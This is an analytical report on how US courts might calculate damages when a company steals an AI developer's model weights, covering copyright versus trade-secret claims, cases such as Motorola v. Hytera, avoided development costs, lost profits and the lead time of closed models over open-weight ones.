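The owner can choose statutory damages instead, without proving any loss or profit. The court sets an amount between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The limit applies per work rather than per copy, so a model would probably count as one work, however many servers the taker ran it on.

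In the worked case, $150,000 is less than 0.01 per cent of the contribution at stake. The developer earns that much from the model in about thirteen minutes. Even if the developer persuaded a court to count a hundred saved versions of the model as separate works, the maximum would be $15 million. Statutory damages would be more useful against an individual who reposted the weights for free, because that person would have no profits to recover and the developer would struggle to prove how much harm that one posting did.

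The owner of a US work must also register it before suing. If the work is unpublished, the owner can get statutory damages and legal fees only if it registered before the infringement began. Selling answers from a model over the internet probably does not publish its weights, so the developer could get these remedies only if it had registered the weights before the taker copied them on 1 March.

The application also requires a copy of the work, which members of the public can ask to inspect. Gatto notes that the Copyright Office sometimes accepts identifying material instead of a full copy, but at least part of what the owner submits becomes public and stops being a trade secret. A developer might accept this for a few pages of code, but it seems to have little reason to risk exposing any of its weights for a small statutory award on a claim that may fail.

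### One theft, two claims: Motorola v. Hytera

Motorola had a strong claim under both trade secret and copyright law when it sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had hired three of Motorola's engineers in Malaysia, who brought more than 10,000 technical documents with them, including source code. Hytera copied parts of the code into its own radios, along with its minor errors. In February 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million.

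The trial judge cut this to $543.7 million because the jury had counted part of Hytera's gain twice. It had awarded both the $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera avoided and the profits Hytera made from that research. Removing the $73.6 million also reduced the punitive damages, which the judge kept at twice the trade-secret compensation. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, then treated the two claims very differently in Judge Hamilton's opinion in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024).

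| Part of the award | Hytera sales it covers | Trial judge | 2024 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: Hytera's profits | 2010 to May 2016 | $136.3 million | Recalculate, probably to about a tenth |
| Trade secrets: Hytera's profits | May 2016 to June 2019 | $135.8 million | Upheld |
| Trade secrets: punitive damages | May 2016 to June 2019 | $271.6 million | Upheld |

The split falls in May 2016 because the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect that month, and Motorola used copyright to claim the profits from earlier sales. It could claim profits back to 2010, although it added the copyright claim only in 2018. The three-year limit on copyright suits runs from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it, and the Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024) that there is no separate three-year limit on damages.

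Most of the copyright award was for sales outside the United States, which US copyright law does not normally cover. An owner can recover for foreign infringement only if an infringement in the United States made it possible. Motorola argued that the engineers had copied its code from a server in Illinois. But Motorola also kept identical copies on servers elsewhere, including Malaysia, and its own expert admitted there was no evidence the downloads had come from Illinois. The court therefore limited the copyright damages to Hytera's US sales.

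The trade-secret award still included profits from foreign sales because Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows. The court counted this promotion as use of the secrets in the United States, which was enough for Motorola to recover Hytera's profits worldwide. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains that copyright requires a causal link between a completed US infringement and the foreign acts, while the trade-secret statute requires no such link between the US conduct and the foreign sales.

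Hytera also argued that some of its profit came from its own work, including a colour screen, a better dealer network and lower prices. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider this argument for the copyright award. The argument made no difference to the trade-secret award, because Motorola could have claimed its own lost profits of $86.2 million plus the $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera avoided. Neither amount depended on Hytera's contributions, and together they came to $159.8 million, more than the $135.8 million Motorola was awarded.

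If the copyright award falls to a tenth, the total will be about $421 million, $407.4 million of it under trade-secret law. Collecting it has been slow. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), held Hytera in contempt and ordered it to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties on a newer series of radios, plus $11.2 million in interest. Critical Comms' *Hytera continues to use Motorola's trade secrets, court finds* (2025) reported in September that Hytera still owed more than $370 million and that the court had not yet settled the copyright award.

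The ruling on servers matters for AI companies because they often keep copies of their weights in data centres around the world. Suppose a foreign company copies the weights from a data centre in Singapore, advertises the stolen model in the United States and makes $60 million in profit, $50 million of it from customers outside the United States. Under the reasoning in *Motorola*, a trade-secret claim could reach all $60 million.

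Even if copyright protected model weights, a copyright claim could recover at most $10 million. It might recover nothing, because a model on a foreign server can answer American customers without any copy of its weights entering the United States, whereas Hytera's radios carried the copied code into the country.

The table compares the two claims under US law.

| | Trade secret | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
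| What the law protects | Secret information, including techniques and plans | The particular expression, not the ideas in it |
| Model weights | Very likely covered | Doubtful |
| Source code | Covered while secret | Covered where a person wrote it; uncertain where a model did |
| What the owner must prove | Secrecy, value from secrecy, reasonable measures, and wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use | Ownership of an original work with a human author, and copying of the original parts |
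| Does the taker's knowledge matter? | Yes: it must know, or have reason to know, of the wrongdoing | Not for liability, but it affects statutory damages |
| Effect of publication | Usually ends protection once the information has spread | None on the copyright itself |
| Registration | None | Before suing, for US works; earlier for statutory damages and legal fees |
| Foreign reach | Worldwide, if an act in the United States furthered the theft | US infringement, and foreign infringement that a US infringement made possible |
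| Compensation | Actual loss plus further unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty | Actual damages plus further profits of the infringer, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work |
| Punitive damages | Up to twice the compensation, if wilful and malicious | None |
| Quick remedies | Preliminary injunction; seizure in extraordinary cases | Preliminary injunction; takedown notice to a website |

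## Counting the development cost the taker avoided

Avoided development cost is what the taker would have had to spend to reach the same result lawfully. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, the jury counted $73.6 million of research that Hytera did not have to pay for. For a frontier model, the equivalent could run to billions. Developers have good reason to claim avoided cost, because most of the evidence is in their own accounts and they don't have to identify any lost customers.

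Nobody can observe what the taker would have spent, so experts normally start with what the owner spent and adjust it. In the worked case, the starting figure is $2.0 billion. The adjustments can remove much of it, and some courts award none of it to an owner that still has its asset.

### From the final training run to the full cost

The quoted cost of a model often covers only the final training run, which produces the released version. Developers spend far more on the work leading up to that run. Engineers test ideas on small models, generate synthetic data (training material written by other models), repeat failed runs and train some models that never reach customers.

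*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the difference for three companies. It was written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing power for research and development when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The total for the third, OpenAI, is an estimate based on press reports.

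| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | R&D computing per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.1 |

Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For the Chinese companies, they divided the amount of computation in each run by the speed at which the chips probably worked, then multiplied the resulting hours by an hourly rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3.00 per chip. The results are rough. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and leaving out the Hailuo models cuts the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, so it omits any hardware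 the company owned. Still, the final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies.

Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent more than $18 billion on R&D computing since 2024. A damages expert has to separate such figures from a company's total computing bill. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that total includes the cost of answering customers' requests.

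None of these figures includes salaries or the price of data. The next table shows one way to divide the $2.0 billion in the worked case. The amounts are invented, but the final run is set at a tenth of the computing cost, which is close to OpenAI's share.

| Part of the development cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Final training run, including post-training | $150 million |
| Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | $1,350 million |
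| Data | $100 million |
| Staff | $400 million |
| Total | $2,000 million |

Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches a newly trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Denain and Wu count its computing cost as part of the final run, so an expert who used their ratios and then added post-training separately would count it twice. The computing power that generates synthetic data is also already counted, in the second row, so the third row covers only licences and payments to people who write or grade examples.

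The total is more than thirteen times the cost of the final run. The taker will object to paying for the experiments, because a follower does not have to repeat everything the leaders tried. It can read published papers, study how the leading models behave, or concentrate on something a rival has shown to be possible. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their money on final runs for this reason. They found that MiniMax did but Z.ai did not, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

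The objection could greatly reduce the avoided cost. If the taker in the worked case could have matched MiniMax's ratio, a $150 million final run would have required about $660 million of computing power in total, compared with the developer's $1.5 billion. With the same data and staff costs, the avoided cost would be $1.16 billion.

Failed runs raise a similar difficulty. It is reasonable to include some cost for them, because the taker could not have known in advance which ideas would fail and would probably have had failures of its own. But the developer's failures may be a poor guide to how many the taker would have had.

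### Research that serves several models

A developer rarely does all its research for one model. Suppose the developer in the worked case spent $2.7 billion on experiments and used the results in two models, each with a $150 million final run. Dividing the cost of the experiments in proportion to the final runs assigns half to the stolen model, the $1.35 billion in the table. If the stolen model earned 80 per cent of the two models' sales, dividing by revenue would instead assign it $2.16 billion and raise its total development cost from $2.0 billion to $2.81 billion.

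Both methods are common in accounting, but neither measures what the taker would have spent. A taker that wanted only the stolen model would still have needed most of the research that the two models share, which could justify charging it for more than half the cost of that research. An expert should first remove experiments that helped only the other model, since the taker would not have needed them. The developer should also divide the shared cost the same way in every claim, so that it cannot charge all of it to this model and then charge it again if someone steals the other.

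Companies pay for research before they release the model that uses it, so Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later. A developer with good internal records could match costs to models more accurately by tagging each experiment with the project it served.

In *Epic v. Tata*, the court narrowed a cost claim in this way. Employees of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology company, downloaded at least 1,600 files from a customer website run by Epic, which makes health-record software. TCS then made a spreadsheet comparing Epic's product with its own. The trial judge rejected Epic's first damages figure because it was based on broader use than the evidence supported. Epic's expert then recalculated, counting only the parts of the software whose secrets appeared in the spreadsheet.

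Those parts had cost Epic $306 million, according to the appeals court's opinion, which Epic Systems (2021) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court. The expert subtracted the cost of code that TCS never received, allowed for the technology's age and arrived at about $200 million. An expert for TCS pointed out that its engineers in India cost 30 to 40 per cent less than Epic's. Taking 30 per cent off $200 million leaves $140 million, the amount the jury awarded.

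The labour adjustment would matter much less for a frontier model. In the worked case, cutting the staff cost by 30 per cent saves $120 million, or 6 per cent of the total. A taker in China might save that much on salaries but spend the savings on advanced chips, which US export controls make harder to get.

### The falling cost of the same capability

The allowance for age could be much larger for AI than for health-record software. Chips improve, researchers find more efficient training methods, and secret techniques become public, so the later a company starts, the less it needs to spend to match a given model.

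If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *m* months it is the original cost divided by *r*^(*m*/12). The worked case assumes *r* = 3. The taker copies the weights two months after release, so the cost on that day is $2.0 billion ÷ 3^(2/12), or about $1.67 billion.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the two sides in a lawsuit would probably dispute it. The time that open-weight models take to catch up doesn't settle the rate, because it measures delay rather than development cost. Falling customer prices are not a good substitute either, because prices also reflect competition and the cost of running the model.

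The starting date can matter more than the rate. The worked case treats $2.0 billion as the cost at release. If the figure were instead the sum of invoices from the year before release, the average dollar would have been invoiced about eight months before 1 March.

| Yearly fall in cost | Counted from release (two months) | Counted from the middle of the spending (eight months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
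| Twofold | $1.78 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Threefold | $1.67 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Fivefold | $1.53 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Tenfold | $1.36 billion | $0.43 billion |

The formula also applies the same rate of decline to every part of the cost. If only computing gets cheaper, and data and staff cost as much as before, the threefold rate counted from release gives $1.75 billion. A lower figure is arguable too, because a lawful project begun on 1 March would spend its money over the following months, while costs kept falling.

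### Whether an owner that keeps its asset can claim the cost

Epic still had its software after the theft, and TCS had failed to win over the customer it was pursuing. TCS called the spreadsheet a stale marketing document and argued that nobody could reasonably value it at $140 million. The Seventh Circuit upheld the award in 2020. Wisconsin law required the jury to measure the benefit to TCS, and the court held that the jury could treat that benefit as a head start worth the research costs TCS had avoided. The trial judge had struck out another $100 million for other uses of Epic's information because Epic had no evidence of any specific use.

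The Third Circuit went further in 2022. A former employee of PPG, an American manufacturer, gave a Chinese glass company a report on a new plastic for aircraft windows. The company then asked PPG's subcontractor to make "the same molds", and the subcontractor alerted PPG. The appeals court upheld $8.8 million in avoided costs, which the trial judge had tripled to $26.4 million as punishment, although PPG showed no loss and there was no evidence that the Chinese company had sold anything made with the technology. The court reasoned in *PPG Industries Inc v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass Co. Ltd*, available on FindLaw, that a benefit can be a cost avoided as well as a profit earned, and that the owner's spending can be used to estimate that cost.

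PPG's case was unusually easy, because the defendant ignored the lawsuit until it faced a default judgment. Even so, the trial judge rejected PPG's first cost table, which contained unexplained terms and estimates of working hours. PPG then submitted a more detailed claim for $9.87 million, and the judge allowed about 89 per cent of it. An AI developer claiming billions should expect much closer scrutiny of its records.

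The Second Circuit, in New York, took a different view in *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Ltd. v. TriZetto Grp., Inc.* (2023). TriZetto makes software for health insurers, and Syntel had worked for it as a subcontractor. After their contract ended, Syntel used TriZetto's secrets to upgrade the software for one large client. Syntel made $823,899 in profit on the job, while TriZetto's expert estimated TriZetto's lost profit at $8.5 million. The jury awarded $284.9 million in avoided development costs, about 346 times Syntel's profit.

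The appeals court threw out that award because it found that the theft had not injured TriZetto beyond its lost profit. The secrets were still secret, TriZetto was still earning money from them, and a permanent injunction stopped Syntel from using them again. Syntel had also never built competing software. The judges thought that making Syntel pay for ten years of development would punish it and give TriZetto a windfall rather than compensation. They accepted that avoided costs could be appropriate in other cases, for example where the theft effectively destroys the secret and nobody can reliably measure the owner's future losses. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)*, a law firm's commentary, reports that TriZetto later won far more than $8.5 million, when a new damages trial produced a $70 million judgment for lost profits.

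The Second Circuit had declined to follow *Epic* and *PPG*, and the Seventh Circuit moved towards the Second Circuit's position in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024). It agreed that avoided costs are available when the theft injures the owner beyond its actual loss. But that further injury may be easy to show. As Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*, Hytera had used the secrets to develop its own product, and the court held that this alone made them less valuable to Motorola.

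In November 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected the requirement of a further injury in *Computer Sciences v. Tata Consultancy*. TCS, again the defendant, had used secrets from Computer Sciences' insurance software to win a $2.6 billion contract and develop a competing product. The court upheld $56.2 million in avoided costs and twice that in exemplary damages. It pointed out that the federal Act covers any unjust enrichment not already counted in the owner's loss and contains no such requirement. If a taker saves $1 million by stealing and keeps using what it stole, paying $1 million only puts it where it would have been if it had done the work itself.

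The Fifth Circuit found that the award and the injunction partly overlapped. TCS had to pay the development cost and was also barred from using its product, whereas a company that had paid for the development itself would own the resulting product. The court kept the award and told the trial judge to let TCS use its own software, but not Computer Sciences' secrets.

That compromise would be hard to apply to stolen weights, because the product and the secret are the same file. Even a modified version would contain most of what the taker stole. A judge who followed the Fifth Circuit might therefore make the developer in the worked case choose between $1.67 billion and a complete ban on using the weights. If the taker could not pay close to $1.67 billion, the ban would probably be worth more to the developer.

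TCS asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an owner must show harm beyond its actual loss. The Court declined on 15 June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026), so the answer still depends on where the owner sues. A month earlier, the Federal Circuit held in *Versata v. Ford* that owners have a statutory right to pursue unjust enrichment and that a judge cannot simply limit them to damages implied by the parties' past licences. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Allows Trade-Secret Damages That District Court Rejected* (2026) reports that the court ordered a new damages trial after the trial judge had thrown out a $22 million jury award.

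Several leading US developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In *Bourns v. Raychem* (2003), which the *PPG* opinion cites, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a $9 million award where the owner had spent $3 million a year on development and the defendant had saved at least three years. The case is older than the federal Act, so it doesn't settle how the court would read the Act.

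In the worked case, the developer could recover $1.67 billion in avoided development costs or nothing, depending on the court. Suppose the taker runs the weights privately for a few weeks until an injunction stops it, and the weights stay secret. A New York court would probably limit the developer to its lost profits, while a Texas court could award at least some of the avoided cost. If the taker had posted the weights online instead, the developer would have a good argument for recovering the avoided cost in both states, because the theft would have destroyed the secret.

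### Would the taker have spent the money?

Development cost is a poor measure of what a model is worth. A developer that spent $2.0 billion on a model nobody wanted could claim as much as one that spent the same amount on a great success. A training technique that one researcher found in an afternoon might be very valuable but have cost almost nothing to develop.

One way to check an avoided-cost figure is to compare it with a separate estimate of the profit the taker expected. In *Computer Sciences*, one expert put TCS's avoided costs at $56.2 million and its expected profits from the theft at $55.5 million. Such close agreement makes the award easier to defend, although the same expert, working for one side, chose the assumptions behind both figures. In *Syntel*, the avoided-cost figure was hundreds of times the profit Syntel had actually made, though TriZetto's lawyer pointed to evidence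 that Syntel had hoped to make $1 billion from the secrets.

A more basic objection is that the taker often would not have built the model at all. Suppose the taker in the worked case expects to make $300 million from the stolen model before the free one arrives on 1 July. It would not have paid $1.67 billion to develop its own model, which probably would not have been ready by July anyway. Its gain is therefore at most $300 million.

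The taker's own documents are the best evidence of the development cost it avoided. If the taker had approved an $800 million budget for a comparable model and cancelled the project after the theft, it saved whatever it had not yet spent. That figure would be more reliable than any derived from the developer's accounts. If the taker had no budget, no suitable chips and no training team, the claim that it avoided $1.67 billion is hard to believe.

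A weak company could too easily use this argument to claim that it saved nothing because it could never have built the product, when it may have stolen the product precisely because its own attempts were failing. The Seventh Circuit found that Hytera was struggling to develop comparable radios in 2006, before it decided to steal Motorola's secrets. Such a company might have had to spend more than the owner did, in which case the owner's cost would understate what the company saved.

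Lawful alternatives also limit the saving. Syntel's lawyer told the jury that Syntel could have used the same material for free under an access agreement with TriZetto. The taker in the worked case could have waited four months for the free model. One compromise is to charge the taker only for the time it gained, as in *Bourns*. If it would have spent $100 million a month on its own research, a four-month head start comes to $400 million. This still assumes that four months of research would have brought it four months closer to the stolen model.

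### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Court cases show what owners claim, which is a poor guide to how much takers benefit. Better evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. The Stasi's database of the information these informants sent back survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how the information affected East German industry.

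The database lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989. In an earlier draft of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords attached to each item to assign it to one or more industries. They then compared the flow of information in each industry with changes in the gap between West and East German productivity, allowing for ordinary research spending and for how far behind the industry was at the start. Productivity here means output after accounting for the labour and capital used.

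Industries that received more stolen information caught up faster. In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in stolen information narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany by about 6.9 percentage points. The Stasi might have concentrated its spies on industries that were about to improve anyway, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only informants already in place at the beginning, and again using the sudden loss of some informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. Stolen information also had no effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if it was helping East Germany.

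The total gain is less certain. The published study estimates that, without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. The draft's estimate was equivalent to a fall of roughly 2 or 3 per cent. Electronics gained far more than the average. According to the draft, West Germany's lead in that industry was 416 per cent in 1989 and would have been 562 per cent without the spying.

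A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the number of files a taker copies is a poor measure of its gain. The effect was strongest in industries already close to the West German level. This suggests that a capable AI developer would gain more from stolen research than a beginner, although weights need less skill to use than the documents and samples spies usually obtain.

The study gives the avoided-cost method some support, because espionage tended to replace East Germany's own research. But ITIF (2022), a US think tank, notes in its commentary on the study that covert efforts produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research. A company that steals a model and stops its own research may likewise save money now but be less able to build the next model, and the avoided-cost calculation doesn't include that loss.

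Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of East German espionage on productivity in West German industry. A taker can evidently gain a lot without a measurable loss to the owner, and the Second and Fifth Circuits disagree about such cases. However, East and West German companies competed very little for the same customers, whereas a taker that sells access to a stolen model competes with its developer.

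## Estimating lost profits, lost lead time and a licence fee

When a thief sells access to a stolen model, some customers leave the developer, which may have to cut its prices to keep the rest. An estimate of lost profit adds together the profit lost in both ways. Unlike avoided development cost, it measures what the developer has lost, but it depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the theft.

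### Cash flows with and without the theft

An expert would estimate the actual loss by comparing two monthly forecasts of the developer's cash flow, one with the theft and one without. The *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, explains that the forecasts may differ only in the harmful act and its foreseeable consequences. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), an antitrust case, the US Supreme Court rejected a damages model because it included harm that did not come from the wrong in question.

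The loss is the sum, over each month *t* of exclusivity left, of:

(*d* × *R* × *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *R*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *R* is the month's revenue without the theft, *d* is the share of *R* that goes to the taker, *c* is the contribution margin and *p* is the price cut on the remaining revenue. The last part discounts later losses to their value on the date of the theft, using a monthly rate *r*.

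The formula applies the contribution margin to diverted revenue but not to the price cut. Serving a customer who stays and pays 5 per cent less costs just as much as before, so the whole cut comes out of profit.

In the worked case, suppose the taker starts selling access at once, diverts 10 per cent of the developer's sales and forces a 5 per cent price cut on the rest. Each month, the developer loses 10% × $1.0 billion × 0.5 = $50 million on diverted sales and 5% × $0.9 billion = $45 million on the price cut, or $95 million. The table shows how the loss grows with the remaining period of exclusivity.

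| Exclusivity left | Diverted sales | Price cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.050 billion | $0.045 billion | $0.095 billion |
| Four months (worked case) | $0.20 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Twelve months | $0.60 billion | $0.54 billion | $1.14 billion |

These figures are not discounted, but discounting makes little difference over such short periods. At 12 per cent a year, it would reduce the four-month loss by about $9 million and the twelve-month loss by about $67 million.

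The share of sales diverted is much harder to establish. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Monetary Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2023), a guide from a US legal research group, describes two approaches. An expert can start from the taker's sales and work out which of them the owner would have made, or can estimate what the owner's revenue would have been without the theft and subtract its actual revenue.

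The revenue the developer lost can differ from the revenue the taker earned. Suppose the taker charges half the developer's price and earns $60 million a month. The same usage would have cost $120 million at the developer's price. If a sixth of that usage came from people who would never have paid full price, the developer lost $100 million a month in revenue.

Some of the taker's customers would also have gone to a third company. Courts accept market shares as evidence of how many. If the developer has 40 per cent of the market and the taker's customers would have chosen suppliers in proportion to market share, the taker would have to win $250 million of usage a month, at the developer's prices, to divert $100 million from the developer. The developer could reply that a stolen copy behaves just like the original, so customers who chose the copy would probably have preferred the original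 to any other model.

The developer must also have been able to serve the extra customers, because otherwise it lost no sales to the taker. An AI company that is short of chips and already limits how much each customer can use might not meet this condition.

Extra costs can also count towards the loss if the theft caused them. The Sedona Conference cites a 1975 ruling that an owner could sometimes recover the cost of stronger security after a theft. But an owner may not recover the cost of investigating a theft without evidence that the taker used the secret.

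### Price cuts

The developer has to show that it cut its prices because of the stolen model. In *Roton Barrier v. Stanley Works* (1996), a dispute over door hinges, a federal appeals court upheld damages for both past and future price cuts. Roton had not lowered its prices to match those of cheaper rivals, whose products it thought were inferior, but it did when Stanley entered the market. An AI developer could similarly argue that it can ignore a cheap model that is slightly worse than its own, but not a cheap copy.

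A California federal court refused damages for price erosion in *PQ Labs v. Yang Qi* (2014), partly because the claim ignored numerous other competitors. This could be a serious obstacle for an AI developer, because other competitors may also push its prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best downloadable model only three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of the price. ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argued that cheap Chinese models could make frontier AI a low-margin business. If the developer cut its prices by 5 per cent but would have cut them by 3 per cent anyway, the taker is responsible only for the other 2 per cent. The best evidence that the taker caused a price cut would probably be the developer's internal emails mentioning the taker's offer.

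Customers may also use the model more when the price falls, which makes up for some of the loss. If the 5 per cent cut leads the remaining customers to use 5 per cent more, they pay about $898 million a month, almost the same as before, but serving them costs an extra $22.5 million. The price cut then costs the developer about $25 million a month instead of $45 million, and the four-month loss falls from $0.38 billion to $0.30 billion.

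The taker could argue that the developer should not have cut its prices. Without the cut, the developer would lose $95 million a month only if the taker diverted 19 per cent of its sales. The cut therefore makes sense if the developer would otherwise have lost more than 19 per cent of its sales, but not if it would have lost only 12 per cent.

The Sedona Conference accepts that damages can continue after an injunction stops the taker, because the owner may be unable to raise its prices straight away.

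### How long the lead lasts

In the worked case, a free model of equal capability becomes available six months after the model's release. The theft happens two months after release, so four months of lead time remain. Published measurements of this lag range from about two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major downloadable model's release and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi was still the best downloadable model. The 64-day figure is the better guide for a damages claim, because it shows how long the downloadable model took to catch up.

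The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release in December. The closed developer's lead lasted nearly three times as long for customers who cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag was longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.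 Because the lag varies by skill, an expert should use the figures for the skills that the developer's customers pay for. The cyber lag, for example, matters little for a model that mostly writes marketing copy.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models to do well on published questions.

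Looking back from a free model's score can also make the lead seem shorter than it was. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and a new one scores 120 in May. A free model that scores 105 in July is two months behind by this method, but nobody has yet matched the May model. Something like this may have happened with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, which leads back to mid-May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using a different set of benchmarks, found that no downloadable model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o came out. The seven-month figure would be more relevant to a claim over GPT-4o's weights.

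The next table applies these lags to the worked case, in which the model is released on 1 January and stolen on 1 March, and the loss is $95 million a month.

| Measurement | Lag | Exclusivity left on 1 March | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 5 days | $15 million |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | 2 months | $190 million |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 175 days | just under 4 months | $360 million |
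| Barry, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months | $380 million to $475 million |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 6 to 8 months | $570 million to $760 million |

The highest figure for the same theft is about fifty times the lowest. Four months of remaining exclusivity is within the range but looks long for general capability in late 2026.

A forecast made on the day of the theft could be even less accurate. Dborin's *Prediction*, a June 2026 blog post from the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on one index and predicted that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a gap of just under five months, which turned out to be closer to the measured gap.

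All these measurements start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that its developer may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. If the developer in the worked case finished its model on 1 October and the thief copied it that day, nine months of exclusivity would remain. Rivals might also take longer to match a model whose answers they cannot yet study.

But the developer had nothing to sell until January, so its lost sales would not span the full nine months of exclusivity. The months before January would cost it money only if the taker launched first and won customers who would otherwise have waited for the developer's model.

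Restricting access does not guarantee a long lead either. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted security teams, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a downloadable Chinese model had strong abilities of the same kind.

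### Losses after the lead has ended

Customers who moved to the taker in May might still be its customers in September. Courts can allow for this by awarding damages for a "head start" that continues after the information stops being secret.

In *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas* (2025), a case about light sensors under Texas law, the Federal Circuit had to decide when the defendant could properly have learned the trade secret. The court chose the date on which the defendant could have reverse-engineered the sensor, even if it only did so later (Crouch, *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas*, 2025). This moved the date from January 2006 to February 2005 (IPWatchdog, *Federal Circuit Affirms Trade Secret/Contract Damages Award But Remands for Interest Correction*, 2025).

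The change did not reduce the award. The National Law Review reports that a jury had found a head start of 26 months and put the taker's profits at $8.5 million. During that head start, the taker had persuaded manufacturers to build its sensor into their products, so it owed its profits on all the resulting sales, including those made after the head start ended. By the same reasoning, if the taker in the worked case signs a two-year contract with a customer in June, the developer could claim the taker's profit for the full two years.

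The owner's lost profits can also continue. In *Agilent v. Kirkland* (2010), a Delaware court awarded damages for three years, plus another year of lost profits because the taker had gained market share. If half the customers who left the developer in the worked case stay away for six months after 1 July, the developer loses up to 6 × $25 million = $150 million more. The loss is probably lower, because some of those customers would have left for the free model anyway.

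A head start can also be shorter than the exclusivity period. The Sedona Conference notes that some courts ask how long an honest competitor would have needed, while others ask how long the taker itself would have needed. If the taker had its own equally capable model due on 1 May, the second approach would limit the head start to two months and the loss to $190 million.

### How many customers would move

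The taker needs a lot of computing power to divert 10 per cent of sales. The developer spends $50 million a month serving those customers. If all of that goes on renting chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the prices Denain and Wu used, it pays for roughly 23,000 to 46,000 chips. The taker would need at least as many, unless it ran the model more efficiently.

A taker in China would find this harder than one in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But if a taker rents chips in the United States, a US court could shut its service down.

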